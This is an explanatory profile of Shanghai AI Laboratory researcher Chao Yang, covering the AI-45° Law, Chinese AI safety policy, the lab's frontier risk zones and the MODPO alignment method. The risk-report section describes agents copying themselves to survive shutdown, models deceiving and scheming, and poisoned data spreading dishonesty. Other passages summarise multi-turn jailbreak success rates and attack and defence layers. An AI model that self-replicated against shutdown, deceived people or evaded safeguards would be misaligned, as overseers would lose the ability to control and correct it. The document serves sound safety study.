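# Chao Yang of Shanghai AI Laboratory: the AI-45° Law and language model safety

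## Chao Yang and safety research at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Chao Yang (杨超) is a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed institute that builds large AI models and studies how to make them safe. Yang works mainly on the safety of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and is the first author of *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper written with Chaochao Lu, Yingchun Wang and Bowen Zhou. The paper argues that the safety of AI systems should improve at the same rate as their capability, meaning how well they perform tasks. Nearly everything public about Yang's views comes from co-authored papers, so it is rarely possible to tell which ideas are Yang's own.

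### How developers train and align a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next fragment of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they run the network over an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust the weights so that it better predicts each next fragment. The result is a base model, which is the starting point for further training. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Some safety work happens even at this stage. Yang and colleagues note that developers of models such as Llama, Qwen and InternLM (Shanghai AI Laboratory's own) filter the pre-training text for safety.

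The next step is safety alignment, which trains a model to be helpful while steering it away from harmful answers. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on questions paired with good answers. This gives the model examples to imitate but doesn't teach it which of two passable answers people prefer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, supplies that information. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits those choices. In the usual version the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Finally the language model generates answers of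 its own, and training shifts its weights toward answers that score well on

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the question, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage of training began. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training tends to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

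Using a single score as the reward is awkward because the score has to balance aims that can conflict. A model that refuses every request, for example, is harmless but useless. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each aim, and much of the alignment work that Yang helped develop is about that decision.

All of this training is stored in the model's weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, including by training the alignment away. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. They rate careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. They also put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. This is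 a practical concern for a Chinese laboratory because the Chinese government encourages open release. One of Yang's papers, "Emulated Disalignment", argues that an attacker can exploit alignment itself.

### From robotics to model safety

Yang received a doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2022, with Fuchun Sun and Huaping Liu as advisers. Yang then did postdoctoral work with Yu Qiao on the security of large models, studying how attackers get past their defences and what might stop them. Yang's personal web page lists the current post as leader of a research group on "Fundamental Large Model Safety & Decision Intelligence", but the newest entry dates from December 2024, so the title may be out of date. The affiliation and a fairly stable set of co-authors are the best way to distinguish Yang from other researchers who publish under the same name.

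The group's double name reflects two lines of work. Yang's listed interests include robotic manipulation and reinforcement learning. One of the selected publications, from 2023, is about offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from a fixed record of past behaviour instead of by new trial and error. This is useful preparation for alignment research, since RLHF also involves learning from rewards.

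The page announces twelve accepted papers between February and December 2024. A little over half deal with safety or alignment. These include a survey of attacks and defences, a benchmark for models that take in images as well as text, and three methods for steering a model toward human preferences, two of which are MODPO and weak-to-strong search. The other papers try to improve or measure models' capabilities, such as answering questions about video, writing code for robots, and following instructions. Yang has therefore worked on both safety and capability, the two quantities that the AI-45° Law compares.

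A small group wrote the alignment papers. Zhanhui Zhou, Zhichen Dong, Zhixuan Liu and Jie Liu recur as authors, and Qiao is the senior figure on many of the papers. Yang's name usually appears near the end of the author list, where machine-learning papers tend to put supervisors. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's internal state already carries features of the whole answer before the model produces the first word, and it includes a statement of who did what. Zhanhui Zhou proposed the idea in discussion with Dong, Dong ran the experiments, and Zhixuan Liu gave feedback. Yang and Chaochao Lu "supervised and managed the group". This one statement doesn't establish how the earlier papers were produced, but it fits their author lists and is a reason not to credit Yang personally with every method in the papers that carry Yang's name.

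### The laboratory and its safety center

Lu is one of four people who wrote the AI-45° paper, all of whom give their address as the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. Yang is listed first, and the corresponding author is Bowen Zhou, who directs the laboratory and also holds a Tsinghua affiliation. The paper therefore has the director's authority behind it, as well as presenting the views of a group leader.

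The laboratory opened in July 2020 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. In a profile for job-seekers, it calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute". According to *Profile: Shanghai AI Lab* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, large companies drive AI development in the United States, whereas in China state-backed laboratories of this kind are among the leaders, with ample computing resources and a growing role in governance. Zhou, previously chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and head of AI research at the online retailer JD.com, became director in July 2024 and argued in a speech that summer for moving investment toward safety. The laboratory publishes tests of whether models share human values, withstand attacks and refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction. It also leads Chinese standards work on language models.

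An institute that works on both safety and capability has an obvious reason to like a principle under which the two rise together. The laboratory's enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of the principle's merit, though this doesn't make the principle wrong.

The AI-45° Law has become something of a brand for the laboratory, whose safety researchers publish models under the name AI45Lab. They summarise their aim as a move from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI", meaning from repairing finished systems to building safety in. According to Zhou's Tsinghua page, the Center produced *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025). The report covers seven kinds of danger and sorts models into red, yellow and green zones under the AI-45° Law. The page also states that international safety institutions have adopted the framework, though this claim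 is self-reported.

The credits of *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the report on a model that the laboratory built to show safety and capability improving together, give the clearest picture of Yang's rank. Zhou was scientific director of the very large team and Lu was overall technical lead, with Jing Shao and Yingchun Wang as co-leads. Nine "core leads" ran major workstreams. Yang ranked below them as one of four "leads", a title given only to people who managed a sub-team for the whole project. Zhixuan Liu, Zhanhui Zhou and Dong are listed further down in various contributor grades, which means much of the alignment circle joined the larger effort.

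Yang's name is missing from several of the laboratory's main safety publications since then. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which updated the risk report in February, lists 21 authors, including Lu and Zhou. Both are also authors of *Position* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a conference talk that reuses the 45° line and places MODPO, a method from the alignment researchers around Yang, on the graph. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed in October, on automating repeated rounds of attack and safety training. It again lists Lu and Zhou but not Yang. Yang may have moved to other subjects or another post, or a big laboratory may just spread its papers among many people.

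### Who speaks for the laboratory abroad

Zhou and Lu also do most of the public speaking outside China, mainly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At these meetings, senior scientists from China and the West draft joint statements on extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin launched the series in October 2023. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) counts five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, most recently, London in April 2026.

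The Venice meeting of 6–8 September 2024 is the most relevant to Yang's work. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), it dealt with how to enforce "red lines", thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Lu as a signatory of the Venice statement. Less than four months later, the AI-45° paper took its red lines from these dialogues. They could plausibly have reached the paper through Lu, though anyone could read the published statements.

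Zhou took part in 2025, when the series came to Shanghai and the laboratory co-hosted it. The organisers' page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, names Zhou alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Russell, and lists AI deception and escape from human control as the main subjects.

Singapore runs a parallel series of conferences. Lu and a colleague, Jingren Wang, attended the first in April 2025, which produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). At the second, in May 2026, Zhou sat on the steering committee and four more people from the laboratory contributed. Yang is not on the 2026 list. Yang's documented role is in research and supervision, so Zhou is a better source for the laboratory's diplomatic position.

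### AI safety in China in 2026

The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China in international discussions. Tsinghua is its central member, and Shanghai AI Laboratory also belongs. China has no single government body that tests frontier models as the British AI Security Institute does. As of June 2025 the association showed few signs of taking on testing itself, although some members, including the laboratory, ran their own evaluations. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backs the association more because it wants to take part in global governance than because it is deeply concerned about catastrophe.

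Standards may give the laboratory more direct influence. In March 2026 TC260, the country's main standards body for AI safety, set up a working group on the subject, chaired by Zhou, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and similar bodies. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published a few days later were more practical: agent safety, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people.

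Zhou criticised the industry more sharply that summer, arguing in the official magazine of China's internet regulator that the country must stop treating AI safety as an afterthought, with companies building models first and adding guardrails later. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reported the article on 5 June. Yang, Zhou and their co-authors had made almost the same criticism in December 2024, when they objected to a "reactive approach" that brings in safety measures only after developers have built a model and found its weaknesses.

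Six weeks later, on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official English text of his speech, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*, includes a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (失控). The Chinese text also says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly such measures must improve, which the English omits. That sounds much like the AI-45° Law, but it is poor evidence that Yang's paper influenced the speech. Singer and colleagues trace the official call for equal emphasis on development and safety to at least the generative AI regulation of July 2023, well before Yang's paper, and the paper may just as well have borrowed from the official language.

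The meaning of Xi's phrase is also open to dispute. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identifies it as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter testing before release, even as Xi continues to promote open source. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group links the change of tone to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier, where the problem starts to seem less distant, but notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

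## The AI-45° Law: safety in step with capability

Bowen Zhou presented the AI-45° Law on 4 July 2024, at the plenary session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'clever' and trustworthy"), by 郜, 叶 and colleagues (2024) in the Xinmin Evening News, describes the graph he showed, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Zhou said that capability was growing exponentially while safety work was scattered and came too late, which left AI development limping (跛脚). His remedy, the "AI-45° law of balance", was that development should roughly follow the 45° line over the long run.

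Yang and Zhou's paper followed in December. Its "law" is a recommendation rather than an observed pattern, and they object that AI systems don't follow it.

### From "crippled AI" to a line on a graph

The argument starts from the claim that capability has outrun safety. Yang and colleagues support this with citations and offer no measurement of their own. Zhou at least gave a cause in his speech, saying that safety gets less talent, computing power and commercial backing than capability does. That seems right, but the difference in investment doesn't show how safe the models are.

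More direct evidence came in October 2026, when Zheng and colleagues tested four leading models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5, with an attack called X-Teaming, in which AI agents adapt their requests over a long conversation. The attack succeeded in 57% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, so great capability doesn't ensure robust safety. It is harder to tell whether the gap between capability and safety is widening, because that would require repeating the same tests over several years.

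The next premise is that existing safety work can't close the gap. The paper calls the result "crippled AI", its English term for Zhou's limping walker. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, uncovers some but never all of them. People can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Guardrails added to a finished model often make it less useful. Defences also transfer badly, so a method that protects an image classifier may do nothing for a speech recogniser.

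Yang and colleagues conclude from this that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate. They allow some flexibility "within a defined range", but they never define the range.

Zhou's speech added that development must not stay above the line for long either, because this would hold back progress and industrial use. The December paper doesn't spell this out, but *R²AI*, a later position paper from the laboratory by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), warns that rising above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation". The same passage associates long periods below the line with catastrophic misalignment. If one error delays products and the other may be irreversible, a sensible rule would lean toward safety rather than treat the two errors symmetrically, as the line does.

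### Equal rates, equal levels and the choice of scale

There is a gap in the logic, too. If safety has fallen behind, improving both at the same rate will keep it behind.

Suppose a system scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, each out of 100. If a new version gains 10 points on both, it has moved at exactly 45° but is still 40 points below the diagonal, at 90 and 50. For the original system to reach the diagonal by the time capability hits 100, safety would have to gain 60 points while capability gained 20, a slope of about 72°. Equal rates of improvement therefore produce equal levels only if the system starts on the diagonal. The paper's definition is about rates, but its graph and its complaint about lagging safety are about levels. Reading the law as a requirement for equal levels is more useful for safety, and it would require years of development well above 45°.

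The choice of scale causes more trouble because it changes the slope. If safety is scored out of 50 instead of 100, the same improvement counts as 5 points instead of 10, and the slope drops from 45° to about 27° although the system has not changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which defines a gap between AI capability and human control, limits the comparison to "fixed, commensurate scales" and adds that the equations are not evidence that capability is outpacing control. Showing that would require operational measurements.

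Capability and safety have no common scale. One popular measure of capability is the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks can be counted as a gain of seven hours or as three doublings, and the choice changes the shape of any curve. The matching gain in safety is not obvious. It might be halving the success rate of attacks, but a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both halvings, and they matter differently to someone deciding whether to release a model.

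Sun and colleagues try to document the imbalance by plotting leading models from several companies, and they point out that capability scores are much higher than safety scores. But a 90 for capability and a 60 for safety show a deficit only if the two tests are equally hard. A benchmark designer could reverse the gap by writing harder capability questions. The diagonal illustrates the idea of balance, but using it to measure balance would require agreed units, and the researchers who proposed the law have not suggested any.

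### Red lines, yellow lines and risk zones

The red and yellow lines are easier to apply. Yang and colleagues take five red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. These are in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. The yellow line is an earlier threshold. Systems that haven't reached it need only basic testing, while those past it need stricter safeguards. The paper presents this approach as an extension of policies like Anthropic's, which tie safeguards to capability.

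It isn't entirely clear what the yellow line measures. In the 2024 text, it signals that a system's capabilities are nearing a dangerous level. Sun and colleagues instead define it as a warning that capability has begun to outpace safety. If two models were equally capable but only one was well protected, they would get the same warning under the 2024 wording and different ones under the later wording.

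The laboratory's July 2025 risk report used the red and yellow lines to define three zones. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. A model in the green zone is fit for routine deployment with monitoring. The yellow zone calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and the red zone for suspending development, deployment or both. Chen and colleagues name the AI-45° Law as their guide, but they don't derive the zones from an angle. They ask where a model would operate, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would make the harm possible.

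Chen and colleagues tested 18 models, and none crossed a red line. The newest version of the report, 1.5 from February 2026, covers five of the original seven risks and adds newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its overview table no longer assigns zones, so its results cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

| Risk | Zone in July 2025 | Newer finding, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
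| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line | Agents solve easy and medium tasks but fail at long plans |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Reasoning models persuade much better than earlier ones |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Training data with 1–5% bad examples can spread dishonesty |
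| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line | Agents pick up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Many agents copy themselves under threat, but few escape |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No update |

Some newer results are encouraging. Liu and colleagues report that a training method reduced models' susceptibility to persuasion by up to 62% without lowering general capability. They also let agents rewrite their own instructions after reading Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave four models the instructions written by one of these agents, which ran on MiniMax-M2.1, and attacked the models. All four became slightly or considerably harder to fool. But Moltbook had unusually many posts about security, and a forum with fewer such posts might have had the opposite effect.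 Written safety reminders did little against the bad habits agents acquired from memory and tools.

In the self-replication test, the researchers told each agent to keep its service running while an automated process kept shutting copies down. Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, started more copies where the shutdowns were happening. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, setting up a separate copy elsewhere in 70% of runs with its extended reasoning switched off. Because staying available was the assigned task, the results are good evidence of the ability to self-replicate but weak evidence of any tendency to do so unprompted.

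Liu and colleagues note that in the earlier self-replication tests, some highly capable models stayed within their limits, while others of similar ability made copies without restraint. This supports treating safety as a separate axis, since capability alone doesn't determine the risk. However, in the 2025 report, newer models' safety scores gradually declined for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, which is the pattern that worried Zhou.

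In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt the laboratory's red and yellow lines for open-weight models. They argue that warning thresholds for these models should be more conservative because the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model after release. This complicates a law that tolerates short dips below the 45° line, since a model published during a dip stays in circulation after the company's safety work has caught up.

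### The Causal Ladder

Yang and colleagues also classify safety techniques, using a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", where AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They borrow the ladder from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who arranged questions about cause and effect on three rungs. *Association* covers what goes with what, such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often. *Intervention* covers the effects of an action, such as what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone. *Counterfactuals* cover what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

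The paper matches each rung with a layer of techniques:

- **Approximate alignment** corresponds to association. Developers fit a model to examples of good behaviour, mainly by supervised fine-tuning, or use machine unlearning to remove the influence of particular data.
- The **intervenable** layer corresponds to intervention. People or other models correct the system during training, as in RLHF, or researchers change its internal features to see how its behaviour responds.
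- The **reflectable** layer corresponds to counterfactuals. The system examines its own choices and uses a model of the world to work out what a different action would have led to.

In addition to the layers, Yang and colleagues define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The higher levels depend more on reflection. In December 2024 they placed models trained with RLHF at the perception level and OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, at the reasoning level. They considered o1 a basic example of the reflectable layer.

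The link to Pearl is loose. His rungs rank questions that a reasoner can answer, and data from a lower rung generally isn't enough to answer a question on a higher one. The paper ranks what engineers do to a model, and by intervention it sometimes means a model reasoning about interventions and sometimes a researcher intervening on the model. It counts RLHF as intervention because people give feedback, but that doesn't mean the trained model understands causes any better.

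*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, also questions how the ladder sorts research into layers. The ladder puts machine unlearning on the bottom layer and RLHF on the middle one, although unlearning often means training a model to avoid unwanted behaviour, much as RLHF does. It lists counterfactual interpretability as an advanced form of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings), but the former term mostly refers to methods for older kinds of machine learning. The essay's broader criticism is that the ladder names research areas without giving a detailed plan for making AGI safe. Some entries, such as "scalable oversight", are goals that nobody yet knows how to reach.

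The laboratory's own publications support the objection about sorting. According to 郜 and colleagues, Zhou's July 2024 speech placed techniques for aligning models with human preferences at the lowest level. The December paper moved RLHF up to the middle level. *R²AI*, which extends the ladder to five levels, moved it back to the lowest.

The best reply to the charge that the paper lacks a finished plan is that Yang and colleagues present the ladder as a taxonomy, describe their lists as incomplete, and leave refinement and empirical validation to future work. Even a rough taxonomy can help a research manager notice that nearly all current effort is in one area. But a taxonomy is less than Zhou offered, since he presented the ladder as a path to the 45° line, and a taxonomy can't show a developer how far along that path a given model has come.

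### Safeguards first, or stronger shields

A stricter school holds that safeguards should be in place before capability arrives. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on one version, a proposed upper limit on capability and autonomy beyond which people could no longer keep effective control, and adds limits on who may use the capabilities below it. It also notes that some developers have committed to pause if their safeguards fall behind. The AI-45° Law, by contrast, lets capability rise indefinitely as long as safety rises too, and holding capability still during a long period of safety work would break Zhou's rule against staying above the line.

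*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes the conflict precise. In its model, capability F rises from 0 to 1, and the hazard at any moment is at least

h(F) · e^(−S),

where h(F) is the hazard at that capability without safety knowledge, and S is the amount of safety knowledge so far. If the hazard must stay below a ceiling c, then S has to reach at least ln[h(1)/c] by the time capability gets to 1. Suppose the unprotected hazard would be 100 times the ceiling. The requirement is then about 4.6 units of safety knowledge. A laboratory that can add at most half a unit a year needs more than nine years, and if the deadline is sooner, no schedule can meet both demands. Something has to give, either the date or the ceiling.

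By the same formula, keeping h(F) · e^(−S) constant requires safety knowledge S to grow by h′(F)/h(F) for each unit of capability F. A 45° slope is right throughout only if this ratio always equals 1, which means the unprotected hazard h(F) is proportional to e^F. If a new ability adds no danger, safety needn't grow at all, but if it suddenly makes a weapon easier to build, safety must grow much faster than capability.

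That is also the best argument against the law from people who worry about slowing useful work. A model that gets better at translating recipes doesn't obviously need an equal gain in protection against bioweapons. According to the Logogram essay, Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has argued that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer is to build stronger shields. Yet Huang had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, and he has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, which is close to Zhou's position. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has a deeper doubt. He thinks intelligence requires some freedom, so machines can't become intelligent and remain completely under control. If he is right, capability and safety conflict, and keeping them in step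 may be hard however much money goes into safety.

Yang and colleagues can partly answer the complaint about useful work, because their yellow line requires only basic testing for less capable systems. But this answer relies on thresholds, and so does the requirement of suspension in the red zone. The parts of the framework that would change a developer's decision are closer to the stricter school than to a 45° line.

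### Who uses the law

The laboratory's researchers now state the law more forcefully, but it has become less central to their method. The 2024 paper said that safety and capability should "ideally" advance together, whereas Sun and colleagues write that they "must coevolve". *R²AI* then proposes a three-step procedure. Developers first verify that a system is within a defined safety margin. They design each upgrade, using simulated attacks and continual retraining, so that the system stays within the margin. Repeating this is supposed to keep the system safe indefinitely, by the same logic as a proof by induction. If a red-line event occurs, developers stop, redraw the margin and rebuild from a verified version.

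This is a test of levels, and it is better than the slope because it doesn't require comparing a point of safety with a point of capability. Its weakness is the middle step, where somebody has to establish that every upgrade stays within the margin, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. *R²AI* proposes a research programme for establishing this but doesn't demonstrate it.

The SafeWork-R1 report names the law in its subtitle. *ReSI*, the October 2026 system for automated rounds of attack and safety training, cites it only once, in a group of references on balancing safety with helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues use a different rule there, accepting a new version only if attacks succeed less often and both instruction following and willingness to answer harmless questions stay within a small tolerance of the original model. On the graph this means moving almost straight up. Ministral,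 one of their four models, moved up and to the left. The success rate of X-Teaming fell from 100% to 28%, but the model's score on a test of graduate-level science also fell, from 71% to 66%. Going straight up is reasonable for a model that starts far below the diagonal, though the law calls for safety and capability to improve at the same rate.

There is little sign of the law outside the laboratory's circle. Tse and colleagues adopt only the red and yellow lines, but they come from Concordia AI, which wrote the underlying risk framework with the laboratory, and from Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the framework in its references. Zhou's Tsinghua page says that institutions have adopted the 2025 risk report but doesn't name them. The Logogram essay discusses the law itself, as a summary of Zhou's views. No independent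 research group seems to have used the 45° line to measure a model or to decide whether to release one.

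## Methods for aligning language models

The two main alignment methods Yang helped develop, MODPO and weak-to-strong search, predate the AI-45° paper. They address the narrower problem of making a chatbot follow people's preferences, including conflicting ones, with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Conversation safety in 2024

*Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on how to stop chatbots from producing harmful text. Yang is the corresponding author. Attackers either word their requests to get around a model's safety training or tamper with the training itself. The survey sorts the defences into three layers.

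The innermost layer is safety alignment. Some developers train models on harmful answers as well as on good answers and human preferences, either to make harmful answers less likely or to teach the model to criticise them.

The middle layer guides the model while it answers, without changing its weights. The guidance usually comes from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. The prompt might tell the model to check its own answer, or include a few examples of safe replies. A more elaborate method, RAIN, explores where each possible next fragment of text could lead, estimates how safe the results are, and makes the safer fragments more likely.

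Filters on a model's input and output are the outermost layer of defence. A simple filter rejects text so improbable that it is likely to be a machine-generated attack string. Others use a trained classifier, often another language model, to recognise harmful content.

For a laboratory that publishes its models' weights, the alignment trained into the model is the most important safeguard, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the system prompt and the filters. However, further training can remove the alignment too.

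Dong and colleagues also list thirteen public safety datasets, ranging from 817 entries to more than 137,000. Twelve cover toxic content, but only three cover misinformation and two cover privacy. Only two include Chinese. Some datasets contain bare questions, while others contain harmful statements to complete, ranked answers or whole dialogues. Ranked answers are convenient for multiple-choice tests, but a model that can pick the safe answer from a list won't necessarily produce it.

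The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get harmful content out of the model. The result depends heavily on who or what judges the answers. The simplest method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none, so it miscounts refusals in unusual words as successful attacks. Researchers can instead ask GPT-4 to judge, but the result may change with the version of GPT-4 and the wording of the prompt. Finer metrics measure whether an attack still works after small changes, and whether a harmful answer did what the attacker asked. The survey lists the lack of common standards as an open problem, along with false refusal, where a model refuses a safe question because it looks dangerous.

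Newer surveys cover much more than conversation. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 900 papers and follows a model from data collection to commercial use. It cites evidence that poisoned text making up only 0.1% of the pre-training data can have lasting effects that extensive fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers, with a focus on agents that save memories, skills and procedures for later. A saved item that is harmless in one setting can become unsafe when the agent reuses it in another. For example, an agent that a user allows to skip confirmation for a small purchase might save this as a general rule. Measuring the attack success rate once, on single answers, would miss the problem, and blocking one bad purchase would leave the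 rule in memory. The survey therefore calls for repeated tests as the agent keeps learning, and finds little evidence so far on whether repairs last.

### DPO and MODPO

A nurse who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous wants a number, but a counselling service for teenagers may prefer that the chatbot withhold it and give a helpline. A single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons learns something like an average of their preferences, which may suit neither.

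One solution, multi-objective RLHF, is to train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, add up their scores with chosen weights, and run RLHF on the total. Each new weighting needs another run of reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) to get the same result without reinforcement learning. Yang is one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

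MODPO extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a method by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues that trains on human comparisons directly. DPO starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. If π is the best possible model for a reward r, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training, then

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the question x, so it cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. What remains is a reward that can be read off the language model's own probabilities. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, let

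d = log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)].

The quantity d measures how far training has shifted the model toward answer A relative to answer B. The DPO loss is −log σ(βd), and training reduces it by making d larger. DPO uses no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

MODPO changes what the model's probabilities stand for. They now represent the combined reward w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂, where r₁ is helpfulness, r₂ is harmlessness and w is the weight on helpfulness. But the human comparisons in the training data are about helpfulness alone. To use them, MODPO subtracts the harmlessness part from the combined reward and divides by w, which gives the loss

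−log σ( [βd − (1 − w)m] / w ).

The margin m is A's harmlessness score minus B's, both computed by a reward model trained beforehand. When w = 1, the formula is ordinary DPO.

For example, suppose both goals have weight 0.5 and the answer that people found more helpful scores 2 points lower on harmlessness, so m = −2. Training starts from the reference model π₀, so d is initially 0. The expression in the brackets is then 0 − 0.5 × (−2) = 1, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2. The sigmoid σ(2) is about 0.88, compared with 0.5 in DPO. The push toward the preferred answer is proportional to 1 minus this value, which is about 0.12 here and 0.5 in DPO. Dividing by w also doubles the push, so it is a little under half as strong as in DPO.

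The 0.88 means that 88% of people find the riskier answer more helpful. That answer then leads by 2 points on helpfulness and trails by 2 on harmlessness. At equal weights these differences cancel, and training on many such judgments does not change the model's preference between the answers.

Training with several values of w produces a family of models for users and organisations to choose from. Ideally these models form a Pareto front, meaning that none can be improved on one goal without getting worse on another.

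Zhou and colleagues tested this on two tasks. The first used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF and three simpler methods: generating many answers and keeping the best, averaging the weights of two DPO models, and mixing the two DPO losses. In a controlled version, where existing reward models replaced the human judgments, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF and better than those of the two DPO variants. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while RLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning can easily learn to refuse everything. With the human data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO again had the better front.

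The second task was long-form question answering from a Wikipedia passage, for which the researchers paired overall human preference with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF in all three pairings, although the scores came from reward models trained on the same data. Training one model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task and 9.4 on question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 for multi-objective RLHF.

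The quality results are less certain than the savings because no people judged the final answers. The main experiments also covered only two goals at a time.

### What later work found about trade-offs

MODPO's developers acknowledged that its weighted sum is a limitation. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) points out that sweeping the weights can miss parts of a non-convex Pareto front. Suppose only three models are possible, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on the two goals. Neither of the first two beats the third on both goals, but one of them always has a weighted score of at least 5, so no weighting selects the third and a user who wants a bit of both would never be offered it.

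*One Model for All* (2026) objects that MODPO doesn't consider Pareto optimality during training. This seems too strong, because a model that truly maximises a sum of goals with positive weights is Pareto-optimal. If it could improve on one goal without worsening another, the sum would not be at its maximum. The objection is stronger in practice, where training only approximates the maximum and the loss doesn't compare the models in the family with each other.

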